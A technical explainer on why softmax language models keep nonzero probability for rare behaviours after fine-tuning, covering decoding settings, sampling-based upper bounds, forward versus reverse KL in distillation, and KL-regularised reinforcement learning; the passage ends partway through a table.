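# Mode-seeking and mass-covering training: why fine-tuned generative models keep rare behaviours, and how those behaviours are measured and found

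## How a language model gives every text some probability

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection, which yields a base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, or with rewards, until it follows instructions, solves problems or declines dangerous requests. Many outputs that a base model readily produces stop appearing after fine-tuning. For example, a model that once wrote insults may answer thousands of test prompts without one. That result doesn't show whether the training removed the behaviour or only made it improbable.

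A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero because of the arithmetic that turns the network's internal scores into probabilities. This holds whatever the fine-tuning rewarded or penalised, but the probability can be so small that nobody will ever see the output. How small it gets depends largely on the training objective. Mass-covering objectives penalise a model for missing any part of the target distribution, while mode-seeking objectives let it concentrate probability on some peaks of the target and neglect the rest.

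### From scores to texts

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step the network computes one number per token, the logit. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes how: the network compresses the context into a list of numbers (a vector), each token has a vector of its own, and the logit is the inner product of the two. Nothing constrains the result, which can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

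$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 5, 2 and −4, their probabilities are about 0.952, 0.047 and 0.00012. If fine-tuning pushes the last logit down to −24, that token's probability falls to about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, which is still not zero. Only a logit of minus infinity would give zero, and ordinary training does not produce one because it changes finite weights by finite steps.

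The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens as context. If a sentence has five tokens and each has a probability of 0.01 in its context, the sentence has a probability of $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion. Without masking, no factor is zero, so the product is never zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states that an unmasked softmax with finite logits gives positive probability to every finite completion that the generation rules permit. Developers can mask tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, for example to force a model's output into a valid data format, and a length limit rules out every longer text.

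The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. A language model without masks gives every permitted text some probability, so it has full support over those texts both before and after fine-tuning.

The rarity of a behaviour, however, depends on the total probability of all the outputs that show it, such as all responses that contain an insult. The probability of a single text is a poor measure of rarity because any particular long text is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If a million different wordings of a behaviour each have a probability of $10^{-10}$, their total probability is $10^{-4}$. The probability of one wording is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, and is often far below it.

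The product also doesn't show which tokens make a text improbable. A text of five tokens with probability 0.01 each has probability $10^{-10}$, and so, to a close approximation, does a text whose first token has probability $10^{-10}$ and whose other four are nearly certain. If someone supplies the first token, the model will almost certainly produce the rest of the second text, but the rest of the first text still has probability $10^{-8}$. Truncated decoding and limited numerical precision also affect the two texts very differently.

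### What a test can detect

Full support follows from the formula. Practical support covers only the outputs or behaviours likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples, so the term has no meaning without that number. The frequency a tester observes is only an estimate from one finite set of samples, and it can be zero even for a behaviour with appreciable probability.

Wu and colleagues make the same distinction for correct answers. They argue that many correct completions have such low probability that finite sampling will effectively never produce them, and that training can make these completions likely enough to sample without changing which completions have nonzero probability. They therefore count a question as accessible only if the model's chance of giving a verified correct answer exceeds a chosen threshold $\epsilon$, and they estimate this by recording which questions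 yield at least one such answer.

If one response shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent responses is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 10^{-4}$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this comes to about 10%. The behaviour would therefore not appear in about nine out of ten tests of a thousand responses, although it would appear about a hundred times in a million uses. The chance of seeing it at least once rises to 63% with 10,000 responses and 95% with about 30,000. For the sentence with a probability of $10^{-10}$, a 95% chance would take about 30 billion responses.

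The same formula gives an upper bound on a behaviour's probability $p$ when the behaviour never appears in $n$ responses. At the 95% confidence level, the bound is the value of $p$ that satisfies $(1 - p)^n = 0.05$, which is $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For large $n$, this is very close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. A thousand responses without the behaviour give an upper bound of about 0.3%. Wu and colleagues give the bound for their largest mathematics tests, where a question with no success in 8,192 samples can still have a success probability of up to $3.656 \times 10^{-4}$.

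A thousand responses without the behaviour are only weak evidence that its probability is zero rather than, say, 1 in 5,000. The bound also assumes that the responses are independent, that the prompt and sampling settings stay fixed, and that the checker, human or automated, recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the checker misses half the cases, the correct bound is twice as high.

### How decoding changes the distribution

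At each step, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. Sampling directly from these probabilities reproduces the model's distribution exactly. Most systems alter the probabilities first, so the probability a tester measures depends on both the model and the decoding settings.

The mildest alteration is temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. This raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so every token keeps a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero. If a token is $10^{-4}$ times as probable as the leading token, the ratio shrinks to about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at $T = 0.7$ and grows to about $2 \times 10^{-3}$ at $T = 1.5$, a thousandfold difference between the two settings.

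Truncation during sampling gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, a threshold often set to 0.9 or 0.95. Min-p sampling keeps each token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token at every step, so a given prompt always produces the same output.

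For a single step with four candidate tokens, the settings work out as follows.

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.814 | 0.136 | 0.050 | 0.000003 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.585 | 0.254 | 0.160 | 0.0016 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
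| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These effects multiply over several tokens. In the earlier example of a sentence of five tokens at 0.01 each, suppose for simplicity that one other token holds the remaining 0.99 at each step. The sentence's probability of $10^{-10}$ then falls to about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ at a temperature of 0.7 and rises to about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at 1.5. With a real vocabulary, the gain at high temperature is smaller because tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens also become more probable. If truncation removes even one of the five tokens, the sentence becomes impossible, and the behaviour can appear only through wordings that pass the cut at every step. Those wordings become slightly more probable than before. Top-p at 0.95 can multiply the probability of each remaining token by up to 1.05, which can amount to a factor of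 nearly three over twenty tokens.

Why discard the tail at all? The usual complaint about direct sampling was that long texts degenerated into nonsense. Aboulalaâ illustrates the mechanism with an assumed figure: if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the mass at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model must then continue from it. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offered a theory of where that tail comes from. The pretraining loss for an observed word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero (in the language of divergences, pretraining minimises the forward KL). A model that cannot tell exactly which words are impossible in a context therefore does best to spread a little mass over all of them.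 Hewitt and colleagues write the result as a mixture:

$$P_\theta = \lambda P^* + (1 - \lambda) Q$$

Here $P^*$ is the true distribution of language, $Q$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is near one. On this view, truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by keeping the words that have nonzero probability under $P^*$ and dropping those that have it only because of $Q$.

If $Q$ accounts for at most a fifth of the mixture's mass and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, then a word that $P^*$ forbids cannot have a probability much above $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so a sampling method should keep any word clearly above that. Top-p breaks this rule badly. GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation, including ordinary ones. Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta-sampling, which removes a word only if its probability is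 low both in absolute terms and relative to how spread out the distribution is at that step. Human readers found the long documents it produced more plausible than those from earlier methods.

They acknowledge that their mixture is an idealisation, and call one of its assumptions, that widely spread distributions contain less smoothing, probably the most tenuous. The theory is also incomplete for rare behaviours, because it treats the far tail as noise left over from pretraining. In a fine-tuned model, the tail also holds outputs that were quite probable in the base model until later training pushed them down. Truncation removes both kinds. A test under top-p can therefore fail to show a behaviour either because training made it extremely rare or because the decoder cut a token that had, say, a 2% probability.

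Truncation remains common in research. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026), which studies models that write several tokens at once, samples with top-p at 0.9, and Wu and colleagues measured entropy with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p at 0.95. Commercial practice is harder to establish. Aboulalaâ calls top-p the default in the deployed systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but cites nothing for it. Some providers no longer let users change these settings on certain models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error, as it did on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list the same parameters among those that can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model launched in October 2026. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. In *Request for Compatibility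 Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted a table in which reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, except for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is switched off.

An outside tester of such a service cannot raise the temperature to make rare outputs more likely. If the behaviour never appears in $n$ responses, the tester can put an upper bound on its probability under the provider's sampling settings, which are the ones ordinary users get. The result doesn't show how often the same weights would produce the behaviour under direct sampling. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the tester can choose the sampling settings.

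### Very small probabilities on real hardware

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a few probabilities that are mathematically above zero become exactly zero. In the common 32-bit format, the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to zero, so the softmax gives a token zero probability if its logit is more than about 104 below the highest logit. Without rounding, such a token would be at most about $10^{-45}$ times as likely as the most likely token, which is far too rare for sampling to reveal.

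The random draw imposes a more relevant limit. Many programs pick a token with the Gumbel-max trick: they add an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and take the token with the highest sum. With perfect arithmetic, this reproduces the softmax probabilities. An improbable token wins when it receives a very large random number, but finite precision limits how large that number can be. The program computes it as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a uniform random $u$ between 0 and 1. The largest 32-bit value below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, which caps the noise at about 16.6, so a token whose logit is far enough below the highest can never win. According to the documentation of JAX, a software library for numerical computing, its default 32-bit sampler is biased for events with a probability below about $10^{-7}$. A high-precision mode lowers this limit to about $10^{-14}$ and roughly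 doubles the computation needed for sampling.

The cap has misled researchers at least once. Masked diffusion models start from a fully blanked-out text and fill in the blanks over many steps. Earlier work had found that, with enough steps, they beat ordinary left-to-right models on generative perplexity, a score that is lower when another model gives the text higher probability. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) switched the sampler from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. The score worsened from 31 to 126, while the diversity of the text returned to normal. When they kept the 64-bit numbers but imposed the old cap artificially, the score fell back to 29, so the cap was the cause. It had acted like a lower temperature, favouring probable tokens at each of thousands of steps.

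For left-to-right models, which draw each token once, Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem at 32 bits. That finding concerns the overall quality and variety of text, and does not show that a token at $10^{-9}$ appears as often as it should. The limit applies to each draw separately, so it does not affect the sentence of five tokens at 0.01, but a behaviour that depends on one token at $10^{-10}$ may never occur on a machine with the default settings. Anyone with access to the logits can calculate the probability of a specified text without sampling, however small that probability is, by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities.

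### Rare outputs and rare prompts

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. The elicitation probability, meaning the probability that one sampled response to a given prompt shows the behaviour, can differ enormously from one prompt to the next. How often a behaviour occurs in use is the average of this quantity over the prompt distribution, the population of prompts that people actually send or that a tester has chosen to study:

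$$\text{frequency} = \sum_x D(x)\, p(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of prompts that are $x$, and $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability for $x$. A small average can arise in two ways. The output may be rare for every prompt, or it may be common for a few prompts that are themselves rare.

Suppose model A insults the user with probability $10^{-4}$ on every prompt, while model B does so every time on one prompt in 10,000 and practically never on the rest. Both have an average frequency of $10^{-4}$. A tester who sends one ordinary prompt 30,000 times has a 95% chance of catching A and almost no chance of catching B. Sending 30,000 different prompts once each, drawn at random from the population, gives a 95% chance of catching either. Sampling 300 responses to each of 100 random prompts also uses 30,000 responses, but it has only about a 1% chance of catching B, because at least one of the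 100 prompts must be a trigger. A single response to each of those prompts would give the same chance.

The rule of three has the same dependence. Thirty thousand clean responses to one prompt bound the elicitation probability for that prompt at $10^{-4}$. The same number of clean responses to randomly drawn prompts bounds only the average across prompts at $10^{-4}$, so the model could still show the behaviour every time on some particular prompt. A user who knows that prompt gets B's insult on the first attempt. With A, no choice of prompt helps, so the user has to keep sampling. Most real behaviours fall between A and B, with an elicitation probability that varies across prompts by many orders of magnitude.

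## What mode-seeking and mass-covering mean

To train a generative model, developers need a number for how far its distribution is from the one they want. Most use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome. The average can run over the target or over the model, and the two choices give different numbers. With target $P$ and model $Q$:

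$$\text{forward KL} = KL(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$$\text{reverse KL} = KL(Q\|P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

Both are zero when the model equals the target and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat.

Minimising the forward KL is mass-covering because it heavily penalises a model for leaving out parts of the target distribution. Minimising the reverse KL is mode-seeking because it penalises these omissions only lightly. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, called the forward direction "inclusive" and the reverse direction "exclusive".

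### Where each direction becomes infinite

Suppose the target gives an outcome a probability of 30% and the model gives it zero. The outcome's term in the forward KL is 0.3 times the logarithm of an infinite ratio, so the whole forward KL is infinite. A finite forward KL therefore requires the model to cover the target's entire support. The same outcome adds nothing to the reverse KL, where the logarithm is multiplied by the model's probability of zero. If instead the model gives 30% to an outcome that the target rules out, the forward term is zero and the reverse KL is infinite, so the model must stay inside the target's support to keep the reverse KL finite. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reward training for image models, uses the infinite forward penalty to argue that its own objective preserves variety.

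Between two unmasked language models, the KL at any single step is finite in both directions, because softmax gives every token some probability. "Mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" then describe how steeply each direction's penalty grows as a probability shrinks. For example, suppose a target gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the only models available are a peaked one and a flat one.

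| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $P$ | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Peaked model $Q_1$ | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Flat model $Q_2$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Forward KL, peaked | −0.33 | 0 | 1.57 | **1.24** |
| Forward KL, flat | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.19 | **0.32** |
| Reverse KL, peaked | 0.65 | 0 | −0.06 | **0.58** |
| Reverse KL, flat | −0.13 | 0.94 | −0.13 | **0.68** |

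(Rounding accounts for small differences between the terms and their totals.)

Forward KL selects the flat model because the peaked model gives C a probability of only 2%, while the target gives it 49%, and that one term adds 1.57 to the divergence. Reverse KL selects the peaked model because the flat one puts a third of its mass on B, which the target rarely produces.

The peaked model still has full support. It produces C about 25 times less often than the target does, yet a tester who drew 150 samples would have a 95% chance of seeing it. Removing C altogether and moving its 2% to A would make the forward KL infinite but raise the reverse KL only from 0.58 to 0.68. So reverse KL penalises abandoning a peak only slightly, but it doesn't reward the model for removing the peak's last bit of probability. If the target gives an omitted outcome any probability, moving a small enough probability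 back to that outcome always lowers the reverse KL, because the slope of $q \log(q/p)$ is minus infinity at $q = 0$.

### Next-token training minimises the forward KL

Pretraining has a corpus as its target. Let $\hat{P}$ be the distribution that gives each of the $N$ training texts an equal share. Aboulalaâ writes out the forward KL from this distribution to the model $P_\theta$:

$$KL(\hat{P}\|P_\theta) = -H(\hat{P}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(x_i)$$

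$H$ is entropy, the average negative log-probability. It is larger when a distribution spreads its mass over more outcomes. The corpus's entropy doesn't depend on the model, so only the last term matters for training. Minimising that term makes the training texts as probable as possible under the model, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the term is also the ordinary next-token loss.

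The reverse KL would be useless here because an unmasked model gives some probability to texts that the corpus does not contain, which makes its reverse KL to the corpus infinite whatever its parameters.

Forward KL has no term for the probability a model gives to texts outside the corpus. It penalises that probability only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one and the training texts therefore get less. This penalty is small. A model that matches its target except for putting 3% of its probability on outcomes the target never produces has a forward KL of 0.03. If it instead cuts an outcome that the target produces 3% of the time down to one in a million, and shares the difference among the rest, its forward KL is 0.28, about nine times as much. The network also uses the same parameters for every context, so raising the probability of one training text raises the probability of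 similar texts that nobody wrote. This is how a model can produce new sentences.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) turned this tendency into a measurable prediction in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*. Multiplying all of a fully trained model's logits by a factor slightly above or below one cannot lower its loss. This implies that the model's average entropy equals its average training loss. The loss is the entropy of the data plus the remaining forward KL, so the model must be more spread out than the data by exactly that KL. The prediction held closely for OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, and for the older Pythia family. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models err more by putting probability outside the data's support than by being overconfident in likely tokens. The measurement is an average over contexts, so it gives the size of the excess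 spread but not which texts receive it.

"Mass-covering" is always relative to a target. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers also minimises a forward KL, but to the examples, which are usually much narrower than a pretraining corpus. This is why entropy fell during fine-tuning in the OLMo 2 experiments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a mass-covering objective preserves less of a model's earlier knowledge than reinforcement learning does, because covering the new data can pull probability mass away from whatever the old model did well.

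### When the two directions choose the same model

In the three-outcome example, the choice of direction mattered because neither candidate equalled the target. If the target itself were a third candidate, minimising the divergence in either direction would select it, with a divergence of zero. The textbook contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering therefore holds only when no available model can match the target.

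The standard illustration, which many authors take from Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, fits a single bell curve to a target with several peaks. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a target with two narrow peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Minimising reverse KL places the bell curve on one peak. Minimising forward KL would give it the mean and variance of the whole target, so it would have a standard deviation of about 3 and be centred at zero, where the target has almost no probability. Only about 10% of its samples would then land within 0.3 of either peak, compared with more than 99% of the target's. If the model were a mixture of two bell curves, minimising either KL could in principle recover both peaks.

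Papers differ in how carefully they describe the role of model capacity. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) cites Minka for both labels and says that forward KL may make a model with limited capacity overly diffuse. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) cites Kevin Murphy's textbook for the same contrast and adds that both tendencies may be weaker in highly expressive models, though the two objectives can still perform differently in practice.

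A model that is already close to its target behaves almost identically under either objective. If the model gives 0.48, 0.02 and 0.50 in the example above, both divergences are about 0.0002. Zucchet and Linderman show that the gradients, which determine how training changes the parameters, also agree to first order near the target. The direction of the divergence can matter only when the model starts far from the target, cannot get close to it, or stops training before reaching it.

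### Whether a language model is flexible enough

A language model computes all its logits from one vector that summarises the context. Aboulalaâ gives the vector's length as roughly a thousand to ten thousand numbers, which can be far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A small model therefore can't match every possible next-token distribution exactly, even in one context, although softmax could represent any distribution with no zeros if training could set each logit freely. The model also has to use the same parameters for every other context. Aboulalaâ therefore treats the true distribution of language as one that the model family can't represent.

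Zucchet and Linderman isolated the effect of shared parameters in a toy model. Each context has a random vector of 128 numbers, and a single matrix converts these vectors into probabilities over 64 tokens. With few contexts, the matrix can fit them all, and training with either forward or reverse KL gives nearly the same entropy as the target. With more contexts, the matrix can't fit them all, and forward KL leaves the model more spread out than its target, while reverse KL leaves it less spread out.

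That pattern breaks when the task becomes too hard. With too many contexts, or with targets that spread their mass over many tokens, reverse KL also makes the model more diffuse than its target. The reason is visible when the formula is split in two:

$$KL(Q\|P) = -\sum_x Q(x)\log P(x) - H(Q)$$

The sum on the left penalises mass on outcomes that are improbable under the target, which pulls the model towards the target's peaks. Subtracting $H(Q)$ rewards the model for spreading out. When the target is nearly flat, the sum hardly varies, so the entropy term dominates and the model's entropy rises. Zucchet and Linderman did not see average entropy rise in their experiments with large language models, although they expect it to rise in some individual contexts.

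*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a left-to-right model can easily concentrate on one correct answer by making each of that answer's tokens probable. To spread mass over all correct answers in the right proportions, the model must coordinate its probabilities at every point where the answers diverge. The paper therefore predicts a drift towards a single answer, but the prediction is qualitative and does not estimate how severe the drift is.

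### The dispute over distillation

Researchers have tested the labels most directly in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's probabilities, because both directions of KL can be computed there. Several groups preferred reverse KL because they thought a small student should concentrate on the teacher's main peaks. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that neither label holds in this setting. Their reason was that the bell-curve picture assumes a continuous distribution and a student with a single peak, whereas a language model's output is discrete and can have many peaks.

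They derived how each objective changes a token's logit. If the student gives the token $q$ and the teacher gives it $p$, the gradients are

$$\text{forward: } q - p \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } q\left(\log\frac{q}{p} - KL(Q\|P)\right)$$

With free logits, these are zero for every token only when the student equals the teacher. In toy runs of 200 and 250 passes over the data, students trained in either direction converged to the teacher. Forward KL fitted the teacher's probable tokens sooner, while reverse KL fitted the improbable ones sooner. In *ToDi*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues describe forward KL as raising the probability of tokens that the student underestimates, and reverse KL as lowering the probability of tokens that it overestimates.

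Forward and reverse KL share an optimum, but the same gradients suggest why students may not reach it. The target gives outcome C a probability of 0.49. When the peaked model gives C 0.02, the gradients on its logit have sizes of 0.47 for forward KL and 0.076 for reverse KL. When the model gives C one in a million, the forward gradient is still about 0.49, but the reverse gradient is only 0.000014, some 35,000 times smaller. Reverse KL therefore barely raises the probability of an outcome that has become very rare in the model, even if the target produces it half the time. Wu, Tao and colleagues themselves note that practical distillation stops after 10 or 20 passes. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the equivalence needs a sufficiently capable student and exact optimisation, both of which are rare in practice.

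Models trained with forward KL, the mass-covering objective, usually produce more varied output than models trained with reverse KL, the mode-seeking one. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) distilled a summarisation model of about 3 billion parameters into smaller students. The summaries became less diverse as the objective moved gradually from forward to reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman later trained a student of 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using larger models from the same Qwen3 family as teachers. For every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training texts. The source of the texts had an effect two to three times smaller. Each curve shows a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a result that held for every teacher.

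The labels are much less useful for predicting quality. Wu, Tao and colleagues scored students by their overlap with reference answers. On one test set, forward KL scored higher than reverse KL for a small GPT-2 model (23.5 against 22.6) but lower for TinyLLaMA (22.2 against 24.0). Agarwal and colleagues also found that the best divergence depended on the task. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL because it gave a 546-million-parameter student a loss of 2.42 on real text, against 2.70 for reverse KL. That comparison favours forward KL because the loss on real text is itself a forward-KL measure.

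*Explain in Your Own Words* (Kim and Baek, 2026) still states without qualification that forward KL leads to mass-covering and reverse KL to mode-seeking. That is a reasonable guide to the overall variety of a small or briefly trained student, but a poor guide to how often it produces any particular rare output. In the three-outcome example, the target has an entropy of 0.78 nats and the peaked model only 0.20, yet both produce outcome B exactly 2% of the time.

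### Why image generators can lose a mode completely

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers first observed mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, or GANs, whose outputs covered only a few of the kinds of image in their training data. A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator that tries to tell those images from real ones.

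The generator can produce only images that its function outputs for some random input. Unlike softmax, which gives every possible text a positive probability, it can give a whole category of images a probability of exactly zero. He and colleagues note that generators whose random input has fewer dimensions than their output don't have a well-defined probability density. For example, if a generator turns 100 random numbers into three million pixel values, its images lie on a thin surface within the space of possible images. For such a generator, developers can't compute the probability of a real training image, so they can't directly penalize it for failing to produce that image.

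Maximum likelihood training penalises an image model for every part of the training data it leaves out, just as it penalises a language model for neglecting a sentence in its corpus. This protection ends when the objective changes. Li and colleagues pretrained a small image-style model on a target with several clusters and then trained it to maximise a reward. The model collapsed onto a single high-reward cluster, even with a KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this tendency of KL-penalised training in the title of their 2026 paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*.

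## What reinforcement learning does to a rare behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a grader gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of responses that scored well. The grader may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. If $Q$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $R(y)$ the reward for response $y$, the usual objective is

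$$J(Q) = \sum_y Q(y)R(y) - \beta\, KL(Q\|P_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ weights the penalty against the reward. The best possible model under this objective can still produce every output that the reference model can, including badly rewarded ones, even though the penalty is a reverse KL, the mode-seeking direction.

### The optimum and its support

The derivation takes two lines. Writing $R$ as $\beta \log e^{R/\beta}$ moves the reward inside the logarithm of the KL:

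$$J(Q) = -\beta \sum_y Q(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, KL(Q\|P_\beta)$$

$$\text{where} \quad P_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities $P_\beta$ sum to one. Training can change only the last KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $Q = P_\beta$. The optimum is therefore the reference model with each probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and then rescaled. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* concludes that KL-penalised training is distribution matching, because it minimises a reverse KL towards $P_\beta$.

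For a finite reward the multiplier is above zero, so $P_\beta$ has the same support as the reference model. The slope of the objective shows why. If one output's probability rises slightly, $J$ changes at the rate

$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{Q(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta$$

As $Q(y)$ approaches zero, the logarithm in the penalty outweighs any finite reward, so restoring a little probability to $y$ always improves the objective, as it does when a model minimises reverse KL alone. The penalty also confines the model to the reference model's support, so this kind of training cannot add outputs to which the reference model gives zero probability.

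*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output keeps a nonzero probability. It is correct that no output's probability falls to zero, but that probability can still become arbitrarily small.

Suppose a behaviour has a probability of $10^{-3}$ under the reference model, and every response that shows it earns a reward 1 lower than every other response. The optimum multiplies its probability by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, which reduces it to about $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ at $\beta = 0.05$. If a service samples directly from the model and gives a billion responses a day, the behaviour would appear a million times a day under the reference model, about 45 times a day at $\beta = 0.1$, and about once in 16 months at $\beta = 0.05$. Doubling every reward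 has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because the optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$.

This example assumes a perfect grader. If the grader instead misses 1% of the cases and gives them full reward, those cases keep their original probability of $10^{-5}$, or about 10,000 occurrences a day, and no choice of $\beta$ lowers it. At small $\beta$, almost all of the behaviour that remains at the optimum is made up of cases the grader misses.

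### Reward gaps and reference probabilities

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the preprint of their 2026 conference paper, compare outputs in pairs. The constant $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\log \frac{P_\beta(y_1)}{P_\beta(y_2)} = \log \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

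If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. A correct answer that was a thousand times less likely than another correct answer remains a thousand times less likely, at any $\beta$. This is common with graders that give 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, because all correct answers get the same reward.

When the rewards differ, a small $\beta$ turns a small gap in reward into a very large ratio of probabilities. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.1, and $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward output about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Rewards from a preference model often differ by that much between two good answers, so the optimal policy can put almost all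 its probability on whichever one scored slightly higher.

When one output has the higher reward and the other has the higher reference probability, $\beta$ determines which is more likely after training. In one simulation, two groups of good outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively, under the reference model. The formula predicts that the groups are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.9 \approx 0.132$. In the simulation, the preference switched from the lower-reward group to the higher-reward group as $\beta$ fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

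The paper's title is stronger than its mathematics supports when the correct answers have equal rewards. In that case, the objective preserves any imbalance the reference model already had among those answers, so the optimum is "collapsed" only if the reference model was already lopsided. When rewards are unequal and $\beta$ is small, the objective itself causes the collapse.

A forward KL penalty, $KL(P_{\text{ref}}\|Q)$, gives a different optimum:

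$$Q(y) = \frac{\beta\, P_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward whose value makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards leave ratios unchanged here too, so GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the penalty matters less for diversity than $\beta$, the rewards and the reference probabilities do. (The forward penalty can also add support, because it charges nothing for mass on outputs that the reference model rules out.)

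The direction of the penalty does matter, though, for a rare, badly rewarded behaviour. Its probability falls exponentially in $1/\beta$ under a reverse penalty, but only about in proportion to $\beta$ under a forward penalty. The following results are for the same behaviour, at a probability of $10^{-3}$ and with a reward deficit of 1.

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Per billion responses | Forward KL penalty | Per billion responses |
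|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 45 | $9.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 91,000 |
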